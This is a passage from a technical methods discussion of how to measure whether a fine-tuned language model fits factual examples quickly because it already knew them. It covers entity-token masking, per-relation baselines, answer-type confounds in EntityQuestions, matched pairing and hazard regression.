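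O'Neill and colleagues recommend comparing datasets by how far the loss has fallen from its initial value, to remove the effect of token count. The dataset explained even more of the variance in that improvement, 69–88%, so subtracting the initial loss doesn't make differently worded examples comparable when measuring fitting speed.

Loss was more useful when the text stayed the same. When the model, dataset and type of fine-tuning were fixed, runs with lower loss generally produced better answers by the customers' own criteria, with rank correlations from -0.38 to -0.88. Mean loss can rank two runs on the same examples reasonably well and still be a poor way to compare two groups of examples.

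The inputs in these datasets are also long, averaging between 5,500 and 20,000 tokens for Qwen3. If they had been scored at full weight, the answers would have made up only 2–13% of the total.

### When the model learns each token

A mean loss can also hide the time at which learning happens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation text at many points during the run. The mean fell smoothly. The loss on a typical token stayed at a high level, dropped over a fairly short interval, and then stayed at a lower level. They described each token's curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function:

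$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda_i(a - \tau_i)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $a$ is the training step, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ is the final loss on token $i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the size of the drop. The drop is centred on step $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets how sharp it is. The drops had similar shapes across different kinds of text and differed mostly in when they happened. The researchers could use the distribution of the times $\tau_i$ and one average drop shape to closely reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell.

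The model learned frequent tokens earlier than rare ones, and tokens predictable from the last few words earlier than tokens that required a long context. In an answer such as "The capital of France is Paris", both tendencies would favour learning the template words before "Paris".

Wang and colleagues also ran a cleaner test with artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty they could set. They scored only the final answer token so that the measurement would not be "diluted by easy prompt tokens". With ten levels of difficulty in equal shares, the mean loss fell in nearly a straight line for much of the run, even though the model was learning the levels one after another, from easiest to hardest.

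These results come from pre-training, on validation text that the model was not being trained to repeat. Fine-tuning repeats the same few thousand answers, which could change both the order and the sharpness of the drops. Individual curves are also noisy, and some rise instead of falling. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a convenient way to find each token's main drop and don't claim that learning follows it exactly.

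### Which tokens fine-tuning changes most

Researchers had earlier studied which words change when developers turn a base model into an assistant. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had an assistant model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the token the assistant had chosen.

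The base model's first choice matched the assistant's token in 77.7% of cases, and the assistant's token was among the base model's top three in 92.2%. Lin and colleagues reported that 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, though the 92.2% figure implies closer to 8%. Most of these tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Words that carried information were mostly still the base model's first choice. The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

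This suggests that much of the improvement from ordinary assistant training comes from wording. But the method measures ranks, and a token can stay in first place while its probability rises from 30% to 90%. It also supplies the assistant's own earlier words, so the base model benefits from an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". The comparison uses finished models answering general requests, so it doesn't show how quickly either model learned anything, or what happens when the training answers contain facts that the base model lacks.

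Later studies mostly confirmed the finding about style but limited how far it extends. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) again found that the changed tokens mainly organised the answer and were concentrated at its beginning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that a small number of stylistic tokens is enough to push a base model into the narrower range of outputs typical of assistants. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that gains in reasoning may be less superficial than this work implied. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the ranking method to models trained on reasoning and maths, and concluded that much of the change from supervised fine-tuning concerned "what to say" as well as how to present it. A changed token can't automatically count as a surface token, because it may reflect a change in content.

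The most useful later result for fitting speed comes from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), which found that improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples on tasks such as maths, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model, which learned the required form from minimal fine-tuning and improved its reasoning later, through reinforcement learning.

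If the figure of 100 examples carried over to short factual answers, a model trained on a set as large as Gekhman and colleagues' (6,142 examples) would learn a shared template within the first epoch or two, so a fall in loss during those epochs would be poor evidence of prior knowledge. A gap that lasted for another ten epochs would be harder to attribute to learning the template, though differences in the names themselves could still cause it.

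## Does scoring only the tokens that carry the fact solve the problem?

Scoring only the entity tokens, as Donoway and colleagues recommend, removes the template words from the average. But the loss on a name can still fall without the model learning the fact. For example, the model may learn which answers are common, or that the trainers want "Netherlands" and not "Holland". In long answers, it may also be unclear which tokens carry the fact.

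### Building the mask

The researcher first marks where the name begins and ends in the reference answer. In "The capital of France is Paris.", the name runs from character 26 to 30. If a program made the answer by filling a template, it already has these positions. Otherwise, a text search for the name will usually find them.

The next step is to find the tokens that cover those characters. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can return the characters each token covers, but a token may extend past the end of the name. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *How do language models learn facts?*, where they trained small models on made-up biographies. Their tokenizer would normally turn "1990." into one token, which mixes fact and format, so they put a placeholder in each sentence and filled in the date after tokenizing the rest. The boundary before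 the name can shift too. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that measures what small models absorb from fine-tuning on sums. The software uses exactly the same answer string, including the space before the number, in training and in scoring.

The scoring mask $s_t$ is 1 for the entity tokens and 0 for all others. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from some point in training), the researcher runs the model over the question and the whole reference answer with teacher forcing, and records

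$$\log p(\text{name}) = \sum_t s_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This takes one pass per example, and the model doesn't have to generate anything. The first checkpoint should come before any training to give a starting value.

The timing of the later checkpoints also matters. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) inserted passages about fictional subjects into the pre-training of OLMo and tracked the log-probability of marked phrases at every step. After the model trained on a passage, the log-probability kept rising for several steps, because the optimizer carries over part of each recent gradient, then fell as the model trained on other text. Chang and colleagues therefore used the highest value within 50 steps.

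An epoch in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 48 steps. Scoring a checkpoint from the end of an epoch would measure some examples near their peak and others after the model had been forgetting them for most of the epoch. If the training program reshuffles the examples every epoch, this difference in timing adds noise but doesn't favour particular examples.

### Masking the score or the training loss

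The scoring mask changes only what the researcher records, but applying the same mask to the training loss would change what the model learns. In the eight-token sentence, the entity token's weight in the loss would rise from one eighth to one, so the model would probably learn the fact in fewer steps. It would also not be trained to produce the other seven tokens. The researcher would then be measuring the speed of this altered training run instead of the ordinary one they wanted to explain.

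Changing the training mask can have a large effect. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own correct solutions to maths problems. Its average accuracy on 11 maths benchmarks was 52.8% when they trained on every token and 59.2% when they trained only on the 7.7% of tokens they had identified as critical. Zucchet and colleagues and Chang and colleagues trained on the full text and applied the mask only when scoring, and a diagnosis of prior knowledge should do the same.

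### Names of several tokens

Many names take more than one token, so the researcher has to decide how to combine the token losses. The table shows three invented names, each scored in three ways.

| Name | Token losses (nats) | First token | Sum | Mean | Probability of the whole name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name in three pieces | 4.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| Common one-token name | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 25% |
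| City whose name begins with "San" | 0.2, 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4% |

The mean loss per token is the same for both names, although the model is about 16 times more likely to write the common name than the rare one. Averaging over the rare name's easy later tokens hides how poorly the model predicts the whole name. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish recall, which the model needs for the first token, from completion, which is often enough for the rest. They sum the loss over each answer's tokens. Their accuracy measure counts an answer as wrong if the model misses any token, so a model that misses only the first token scores zero.

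Scoring only the first token works well for the rare name but fails for the city. Many cities begin with "San", so a model can predict that token without knowing which city is meant. Dates have the same problem, since the month doesn't determine the year. Summing the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the name or date avoids both errors because the sum gives the probability of the whole name or date. Marques and colleagues used a per-token mean in the first version of their software and replaced it with the sum, because the mean "is not the probability of any event".

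The sum can be misleading when one answer is the beginning of another. For example, a model about to write 20 may appear to favour 2, and "Guinea" and "Guinea-Bissau" would cause the same problem. Marques and colleagues, who give the example of 2 and 20, include an end marker in the scored string to make the two answers mutually exclusive. But an end marker is a surface token, and its loss falls as the model learns to stop after the name. It seems best to record its loss separately and add it only when another possible answer begins with the same name.

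If a tokenizer splits an obscure surname into five tokens, the model may have to learn the spelling as well as the fact, and the summed loss includes both. Recording the first token's loss alongside the sum shows how much of the loss comes from the later tokens.

### What a model can predict without knowing the fact

Zucchet and colleagues designed their biographies to separate knowledge of a person from everything else that helps to predict an answer. Their standard setup had 64,000 invented people, each with a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. Every sentence gave the person's name and the type of attribute before the attribute itself, as in "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". They trained a 44-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these biographies and tracked its loss on the attribute tokens alone.

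They calculated a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of a predictor that has the frequency of each value but no information about the individual. They drew the values at random from fixed lists, so the baseline for each attribute is the logarithm of the number of possible values.

| Attribute | Possible values | Baseline loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
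| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Field of study | 100 | 4.6 |
| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| Birth date | about 75,000 | 11.2 |

The average is about 6.8 nats. An untrained model that spreads probability evenly over the tokenizer's 32,000 tokens has a loss of 10.4 nats per token, and most of these attributes need at least one token and often more. So the loss on the entity tokens can fall by a third or more before the model learns anything about any particular person.

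The trained models behaved this way. In a very short first phase, the attribute loss dropped to the baseline. It stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people before the model began to learn who was born where. Measurements of attention, which controls how much each earlier token influences a prediction, fit this account. During the first phase, when predicting an attribute, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words that identified the type of attribute.

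A pre-trained model has less of this to learn, because it has already learned roughly what cities and employers are called. But it still has to learn how often each answer occurs in a particular fine-tuning set, and its loss may start higher than uninformed guessing would give. When Zucchet and colleagues tested their trained models on new people, the attribute loss was above the baseline, because the models confidently predicted wrong answers. If fine-tuning starts from this state, the loss on unknown examples can fall a long way just because the model assigns less probability to its wrong answers.

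Their fine-tuning runs also give an early indication of how new and familiar people compare under this stricter score. When they trained a model on new people, it learned very little about them in the first few hundred steps, while its performance on the original people collapsed. In another run, they fine-tuned a model on 120,000 people who had been rare in its earlier training. Accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the early collapse. The comparison is loose because the model could already answer half of the questions about the rare group and the two runs started from different models.

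### Subtracting the relation-only baseline

The same correction can be applied to ordinary factual questions by calculating a separate baseline for each relation. Let $f(a \mid r)$ be the share of questions about relation $r$ whose answer is $a$, and $\ell_E$ the summed loss on the entity tokens. The gain over the relation-only baseline is

$$g = -\log f(a \mid r) - \ell_E = \log\frac{p(a \mid \text{question})}{f(a \mid r)}$$

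A gain of zero means the model gives the right answer only as much probability as that answer's frequency justifies. Suppose 20% of the people in an occupation relation are journalists, and the answer to one birthplace question is correct for only one person in a thousand. The losses in this example are invented.

| | Occupation: journalist | Birthplace: rare town |
|---|---|---|
| Relation-only baseline | 1.6 | 6.9 |
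| Entity loss before training | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Entity loss after one epoch | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Fall in entity loss | 60% | 35% |
| Gain over baseline after one epoch | 0 | 1.7 |

The model fits the journalist example faster, as measured by the relative fall in loss. But it would give "journalist" the same 20% probability for anyone in the dataset. For the birthplace question, it gives the right town a probability about 5.5 times the town's frequency, so it has probably started to learn something about that person.

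How much the baseline matters depends on the rule for calling an example fitted. A model that knows only how often each answer occurs should give "journalist" a probability of about 20%, so it can't pass a rule that requires more than 50%. A strict absolute threshold therefore keeps knowledge of the frequencies alone from counting as a fit, unless one answer dominates the relation. A rule based on the relative fall in loss does not, as the table shows.

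The baseline is also more reliable for a whole relation than for a single example. Averaged over a relation, a predictor that ignores the individual cannot do better than the true frequencies, but it can on a single answer by overestimating that answer. A model that gives "politician" a probability of 90% for everyone will have a large positive gain on every politician and a large negative one on everyone else. The researcher can correct for this by using the model's own average prediction as the baseline. At each checkpoint, the researcher asks the same question about many other people, averages the probability of "politician", and subtracts the log of that average from the log-probability for the person in question. The gain in this example would then be close to zero.

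Even so, a positive gain doesn't always mean that the model knows the fact. Zucchet and colleagues could treat any improvement on the baseline as knowledge of individuals because they assigned the attributes at random. Real names contain clues, so a model might guess that someone called Giovanni Rossi was born in Italy, or that the capital of Toledo District has a Spanish name, without having read anything about either. Relations such as "Who founded [organisation]?" present a different problem. They have almost as many answers as questions, which makes the baseline so high that a model can beat it by learning to expect a person's name or by guessing a plausible surname.

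### How the preceding words affect the score

Under teacher forcing, the words before the answer can give hints about it. "Scott McGrew works as a" shows that the answer is an occupation, and the article "a" makes "actor" unlikely. The model has also probably seen sentences of the form "The capital of France is" many times in pre-training. It may complete such a sentence correctly and still fail to answer the question when asked directly.

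Chang and colleagues measured how much the score depends on the preceding words. They used GPT-4 to write fictional passages and 1,800 test sentences, each ending in a marked phrase. Some test sentences were copied from the passages, some paraphrased the copied sentences but kept the final phrase, and some required the model to combine several sentences from the passage. After the model trained on a passage, the log-probability of the marked phrase rose most in the copied sentences, less in the paraphrases, and least in the sentences that required combining information.

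Part of the rise in the copied sentences came from remembering the wording. When the researchers used a new paraphrase of each passage every time, the difference between copied and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared. Repeating the identical passage gave a larger immediate rise, but the model forgot it faster, and the two methods had produced similar gains by the end of the measurement.

The phrases marked by Chang and colleagues also show how hard it is to isolate a fact. In a sentence about Mars undergoing political reform under Zorgon's leadership, the marked phrase is "Zorgon's leadership". "Zorgon" carries the fact, but "leadership" is fairly predictable after "reform under Zorgon's". They measure progress from the model's own earlier score rather than from a baseline for that type of phrase, so the measured gains could include some learning of the general wording.

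A researcher can reduce the dependence on wording by scoring the name after a sentence the model hasn't trained on for that example. Zucchet and colleagues wrote 25 templates for each attribute and, for each person, used 20 in training and kept 5 for evaluation. If a fine-tuning set has only one template, the researcher could write a second one and use it only for scoring. If the probability of "Paris" rises after the training template but not after the new one, the model has mainly learned a string of words.

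Bare answers avoid this problem but have another. When the answer is just "Paris", its first token has to reflect the form of the reply as well as the fact. The probability is a product of two parts:

$$p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{question}) = p(\text{bare name} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{question, bare name})$$

Learning the answer format can lower the loss on the entity tokens even in a dataset with no stock phrases. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model replies with a bare name 10% of the time and, when it does, writes "Paris" 90% of the time. The probability of "Paris" is then 9%, and the loss is 2.4 nats. After a few steps of fine-tuning, the model replies with a bare name 95% of the time, so the probability of "Paris" rises to 86% and the loss drops to 0.16, although the model has learned nothing about France. The same change in format lowers the loss on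 an unknown answer by 2.25 nats, from 8.0 to 5.75.

This case is less damaging to the diagnostic than a shared template, because only the known example passes an absolute threshold. The fast fit correctly indicates that the model had already stored the fact. But the speed depends on how quickly the model learns the reply format, so it is a poor measure of how well the fact was stored.

Marques and colleagues remove this effect by scoring every candidate answer to a sum, from 2 to 36, and dividing each answer's probability by the total for the set. The result is the probability of an answer given that the model writes one of the candidates, so a general shift toward bare numbers cancels out. For capitals, the candidates could be all the capitals in the dataset. The set has to stay the same at every checkpoint, since adding candidates changes all the probabilities.

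### Answers with more than one name

With the mask, the loss counts only one reference name, but many things have several names. In an invented example, a model is asked which country Rotterdam is in, and it gives "Holland" a probability of 60% and "Netherlands" 30%. If the reference answer is "Netherlands", the loss is 1.2 nats. After training on other questions with the same reference answer, the model gives "Netherlands" 85% and "Holland" 5%, and the loss falls to 0.16 nats. The two names total 90% before and after training, so the model has only learned which name to use.

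Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable names corrects for this. In the example, the loss calculated from the total stays at 0.11. Each name needs to be scored as a complete string, including any article or other words it requires, because "Netherlands" needs "the" before it and "Holland" doesn't. The correction depends on a good list of names, and for occupations, researchers must also decide how close two answers must be. For example, "reporter" may be acceptable for "journalist", but "writer" probably isn't.

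### Finding boilerplate by mispairing questions and answers

When answers are several sentences long, a text search may not find all the tokens that carry the information. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed an automatic test for training data that shows models how to use software tools. They take 1% of the examples, randomly reassign the answers to different questions, and fine-tune a copy of the model on the mismatched pairs. Stock phrases and formatting are still predictable in the mismatched data, but content that depends on the question isn't.

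They then run both the original and the fine-tuned copy on correctly paired examples and compare the loss on each answer token:

$$\text{LD} = \ell_{\text{shuffled}} - \ell_{\text{original}}$$

They label the token as boilerplate if its loss is lower or unchanged in the copy, and as reasoning if its loss is higher. During the main fine-tuning run, their training program gives more weight to whichever group has the higher total loss.

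Models trained this way did better on four tool-use benchmarks. The average score of LLaMA3-8B rose from 52.5 with ordinary fine-tuning to 59.3, and that of LLaMA3.1-8B from 55.4 to 60.0. When Ye and colleagues kept the same weighting but identified the formatting with hand-written rules, the averages were only 49.6 and 50.2. That suggests the labels are useful for training, but individual labels could still be wrong. The researchers could check the labels only on unambiguous formatting tokens, such as brackets and field names, where the error rate was 0.8% in one dataset and 2.6% in the other. They considered the remaining tokens too ambiguous to label consistently by hand.

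The test would have serious problems with factual answers. Suppose the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris." and the shuffle pairs it with a question about Peru. The answer is still a consistent sentence, so nothing in this pair trains the copy to lower its probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The copy learns from the mismatched pairs that the country in the answer need not match the one in the question. The test could therefore label "France" as reasoning and "Paris" as boilerplate, the reverse of what a diagnosis needs. Ye and colleagues saw a milder case in their data, where the test labelled the name of a software function as boilerplate when it repeated a name from earlier in the same answer.

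Bare answers avoid that mistake, but their label then depends on what the model already knew. Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.0 on a known name and 8.0 on an unknown one. Training a copy on mismatched pairs teaches it to expect some capital city but not which one, so its loss is about 5 on both. The test labels the known name as reasoning because its loss rose, and the unknown name as boilerplate because its loss fell. A researcher who scored only the reasoning tokens would therefore keep only the answers the model already knew.

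The researcher could still ignore the copy's labels and use its loss. When the answers are bare names and the shuffle keeps each answer within its relation, the copy can learn the reply format and the frequency of each answer, but it gets no reliable information about individuals. Its loss on a name that the original model didn't know would estimate the relation-only baseline. For a known name, the estimate would be reliable only if the mismatched training had removed the model's earlier knowledge, which training on 1% of a small dataset probably wouldn't do.

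### Finding critical tokens by replacing them

Ruan and colleagues use a more direct test. They take a correct maths solution written by the model, replace one token with the model's second choice at that point, and have the model write the rest. They then repeat this with its third choice. If both attempts end in a wrong final answer, they label the original token as critical. For example, replacing a number often leads to a wrong answer, but replacing "calculate" with "determine" usually doesn't.

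Across five models, this test labelled 6.7–11.6% of tokens as critical. Numbers made up more than 80% of the critical tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and more than half for Llama 3.1 8B. Training only on critical tokens raised every model's average score compared with training on all tokens, by between 0.5 points for Llama and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on critical tokens gave an average of 59.2%, compared with 55.4% when the same number of tokens was selected by the uncertainty of the model's predictions. The model's average confidence was almost the same on critical and other tokens (0.905 and 0.904), so a researcher couldn't have found the critical ones by looking for high loss.

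On a short factual answer, the test works well if the model knows the fact. If the researcher replaces "The" with "It", the model can continue with "is Paris" and still be right, but replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" makes the answer wrong. If the model doesn't know the fact, it will probably get the answer wrong after any change that makes it write the name itself. Every template word before the name then appears critical, so the mask keeps the surface tokens it was meant to remove, but only for examples the model doesn't know.

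Ruan and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by starting from questions that the model answers correctly. In an additional experiment, they sampled up to 100 solutions for each of the 1,459 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed at first, and obtained a correct one for 1,334. They used a different test to find the critical tokens in these solutions. They compared each token's probability in a model already trained on critical tokens with its probability in the original model, and labelled the 15% with the largest increase as critical. This is reasonable for collecting more training data, but in a comparison of known and unknown examples, it would mean defining the scored tokens differently for the two groups.

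For a short answer, a text search for the reference name is simpler than either test and doesn't depend on what the model knows. For longer answers, researchers would need to check the labels against a hand-marked sample, separately for known and unknown examples. If a test finds 95% of the entity tokens in known answers but only 60% in unknown ones, the two losses don't measure the same thing. Researchers could also test invented facts in the same wording, which the model can't have known. If some of these appear to fit quickly, the mask has left in something other than the fact.

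## Which features of the answers must be matched before two groups are compared?

Scoring only the entity tokens removes the template from the comparison, but known and unknown examples can still differ in the names they contain. In the data Gekhman and colleagues used, the two groups had very different kinds of answers before training started.

### The kinds of answers in EntityQuestions

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a test for search systems, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*. They chose 24 relations and wrote a question template for each. They left out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender, but kept two that ask for a country: "Which country is [E] located in?" and "Which country was [E] created in?", where [E] stands for the subject.

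Both relations are among the 12 that Gekhman and colleagues used for training. The table groups their 81,700 candidate training questions by kind of answer.

| Kind of answer | HighlyKnown | All known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 9,846 (50%) | 14,494 (27%) | 1,070 (4%) |
| Capital | 4,160 (21%) | 6,243 (12%) | 572 (2%) |
| Location, birthplace or place of founding | 2,245 (11%) | 12,695 (23%) | 10,143 (37%) |
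| Spouse or child | 2,301 (12%) | 7,629 (14%) | 5,937 (21%) |
| Record label or school | 439 (2%) | 6,575 (12%) | 7,470 (27%) |
| Type of music | 236 (1%) | 5,538 (10%) | 1,978 (7%) |
| Notable work | 301 (2%) | 853 (2%) | 503 (2%) |
| Total | 19,528 | 54,027 | 27,673 |

Half of the HighlyKnown questions ask for a country, compared with 4% of the Unknown ones. There are only about 200 countries, so each is the answer to nearly 80 of these questions on average. Training on one such question gives the model practice in writing that country's name. Most names of spouses and children probably appear as an answer only once.

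A direct comparison of the two groups would therefore partly compare country names with other names. If knowledge had no effect on fitting speed, and country names took 3 epochs to fit while all other answers took 10, the HighlyKnown group would average 6.5 epochs and the Unknown group 9.7. Including all known examples would shrink this false gap from 3.3 epochs to 1.6, because countries make up a smaller share of all known answers than of HighlyKnown ones. Kaplan and colleagues keep only HighlyKnown and Unknown examples, which sharpens the contrast in knowledge but, in this dataset, would also sharpen the contrast in answer type.

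The imbalance also appears in models other than PaLM 2-S. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested factual recall in 31 models from four other families. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, but GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled no book authors.

Some of the country answers that count as known may also be good guesses. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports tests of ten models on 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On most relations, the models did better on popular subjects. On country questions, they did well even when the subject was obscure, and the researchers suggest that the models were picking up clues in names. On relations with few possible answers, the models often gave the most common one. If a model answers "United States"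 whenever it is unsure, every country question about an American subject will count as known.

### Equal shares from every relation

Gekhman and colleagues took the same share of unknown examples from every relation, so half of the country questions and half of the record-label questions in their half-and-half training set are unknown. The known and unknown groups therefore have the same mix of question templates and the same broad mix of answer types, which would remove the false gap in the invented case above.

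A researcher whose training set lacks this balance can still correct for it afterwards by stratifying, which means comparing known and unknown examples within each relation and then averaging the differences:

$$\Delta = \sum_r w_r\left(\bar{T}_{\text{unknown},r} - \bar{T}_{\text{known},r}\right), \qquad \sum_r w_r = 1$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the mean number of epochs needed to fit an example in relation $r$, and $w_r$ is that relation's weight, such as its share of all unknown examples. Both groups get the same weights, so a relation with many known examples can't lower only the known group's average.

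Answers within the same relation can still differ in length and rarity. When asked where Benedict is located (Hubbard County), the model gave wrong answers that included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. The same template can therefore call for a state or a county, and state names are more common and often shorter. If the known answers were mostly states and the unknown ones mostly counties, equal shares per relation would not remove that difference. Gekhman and colleagues don't report the token counts or rarity of the answers in either group, so their data balance is little evidence that the groups match on length or rarity.

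Sorting the questions by exact match could add another difference between the groups. When the researchers checked 100 answers that exact match had rejected, 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but broader or narrower than the reference. An entity with several common names is more likely to be wrongly labeled Unknown than one with a single name.

How well the model knows the "known" examples also varies by relation. Among known examples, 78% of those about the country where something was created are HighlyKnown, compared with 6% of those about record labels. This difference might explain a small gap for record labels and a large one for countries, which is a reason to look at the gap in each relation before averaging.

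### One familiar form for every answer

The answers in EntityQuestions are already bare names. In a dataset with mixed wording, the researcher can rewrite every answer as a bare name, with one name per entity and the same capitalisation and end marker throughout. This changes the training run, so the result applies to the rewritten examples and may not explain the speeds in the original run. The researcher has to rewrite the answers before sorting the examples into known and unknown, because a model may be able to give an answer in one form but not in another.

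The wording of the question also matters. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and measured how often each model still gave the capital it had learned in pre-training. Changing only the wording of the question shifted that rate by up to 95 percentage points in Qwen3-14B. The false statement probably makes models more sensitive to wording than an ordinary quiz question would, but the result is a good reason to use the same question template for both groups.

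Even when all the answers share a format, they can be slow to fit if that format is unfamiliar to the model. Suppose the reference answers to country questions are the numerical codes used in international statistics, where France is 250. A model that knows the Eiffel Tower is in France may only weakly associate France with 250, and would then need many repetitions to fit the example. The slow fit would reflect how the answer was coded, not whether the model knew the fact. If only some of the examples used codes, they would look less well known than the rest.

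Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, measured how much the format and the type of information affect learning. They produced nearly 700 fine-tuned versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash and ran six kinds of test on each, for over 4,000 experiments in total. They invented most of the facts, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the differences. They also kept the amount of training text for each fact about the same across formats.

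Models trained on question-answer pairs did best or nearly best on every kind of test except reasoning problems. Models trained on encyclopedia-style articles did worse even at filling in blanks in articles. This difference between training formats could easily distort a comparison, because a developer may have quiz questions for familiar facts but only documents for new ones.

The models were also less accurate on numbers than on other facts, and Zhao and colleagues found no convincing explanation for the difference. The wrong numbers were usually of the right order of magnitude, such as 912 for 578. EntityQuestions has no relations with numerical answers, so this difference can't explain the gap there, but it could matter in a dataset where the unknown facts are mostly recent statistics.

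Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though they increased the training data and epochs to match. Known and unknown examples should be in the same training run, because a run with fewer facts may be easier for reasons unrelated to knowledge. The researchers measured accuracy after training, not speed, so their results don't show how many epochs any of these differences would add.

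### Pairing answers of the same length

Within a relation, the researcher can pair each known example with an unknown one whose answer has the same number of tokens. The table shows ten invented examples from one relation.

| Tokens in the answer | Epochs to fit, known | Epochs to fit, unknown | Pair drawn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 2 and 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 and 9 | 5 |
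| 3 | 7 | 11, 12 | 7 and 11 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 14 | none | – |

Without pairing, the known examples average 3.6 epochs and the unknown ones 10.4, a gap of 6.8. The three pairs have an average gap of 4.3, so more than a third of the original gap came from answer length. When there are several candidates for a pair, the researcher should draw one at random without looking at the epochs. Another draw could have given an average gap from 4.0 to 4.7, so it helps to repeat the draw many times or average all the examples of each length.

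Pairing used only six of the ten examples, and it discards a larger share of real data. The counts by relation that Gekhman and colleagues report allow at most 7,164 pairs of HighlyKnown and Unknown examples. This would discard 63% of the HighlyKnown examples and 74% of the Unknown ones, even before matching on length. Pairing Unknown examples with any known example would allow 26,359 pairs and keep 95% of the Unknown ones, but the model gets many of those known answers right only occasionally.

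Matching may also leave an unusual set of known examples. If unknown answers tend to be long and rare, the known answers matched to them will be long, rare names that the model happens to know. A gap in fitting speed measured on those pairs may not hold for short, common answers like "Paris".

### Equal length, unequal information

Two answers can have the same number of tokens and still differ greatly in how much the model has to learn. The table gives two invented answers to "Where was [E] educated?", with the loss the model would have on each token if it knew what kind of answer to expect but nothing about this person.

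| Answer | Loss on each token (nats) | Sum | Tokens with a loss above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university whose name begins "University of" | 0.6, 0.1, 5.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 6.0 | 1 |
| A small school with a rare name | 4.5, 3.8, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6 | 17.0 | 5 |

The university's name and the school's name both have five tokens and belong to the same relation, so stratifying by relation and matching on length would treat them as equivalent. But the model has only one hard token to learn in the university's name and five in the school's. If known people mostly attended universities with predictable names, the model would fit the known examples faster even if it had stored nothing about those people.

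Matching answers on their summed loss is better than matching them on token count. The researcher can estimate this loss by scoring the same answer after the same question about many other people, as for the relation-only baseline. The loss on the actual question is the wrong measure because it is low when the model knows the answer, so matching on it would pair known examples with unknown ones that the model almost knew.

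The closest match is a pair of questions with the same answer. Suppose two people were born in Chicago, and the model knows this about one of them but not the other. The two answers have identical tokens, equally rare names and the same number of repetitions in the training set, so none of these can explain a difference in speed. Such pairs also partly protect against default guesses. If the model answered "Chicago" for everyone, both questions would count as known and the pair would drop out. However, a correct guess based on a clue in one person's name could still be counted as knowledge.

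This works for countries, cities, record labels and types of music, because those answers repeat. It rarely works for spouses and children, so the remaining pairs would cover only some of the relations.

### Regression instead of pairing

A regression can use all the examples. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method from medical statistics that also handles examples the model hasn't fitted by the end of training. Adapted to factual questions, it could take the form

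$$h_r(t) = h_{0,r}(t)\,\exp\left(\beta_K K + \beta_I I + \beta_F \log F\right)$$

The hazard $h_r(t)$ is the rate at which the model fits examples in relation $r$ at epoch $t$, among those it hasn't yet fitted. Each relation has its own baseline $h_{0,r}(t)$, which stratifies the comparison by relation. $K$ is 1 for a known example and 0 for an unknown one, $I$ is the length of the answer in tokens or, better, its summed loss from the previous table, and $F$ is the number of times the answer occurs in the training set. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta_K}$ compares known and unknown examples that have the same relation, $I$ and $F$. A ratio of 2 means that the model fits known examples at twice the rate of unknown ones.

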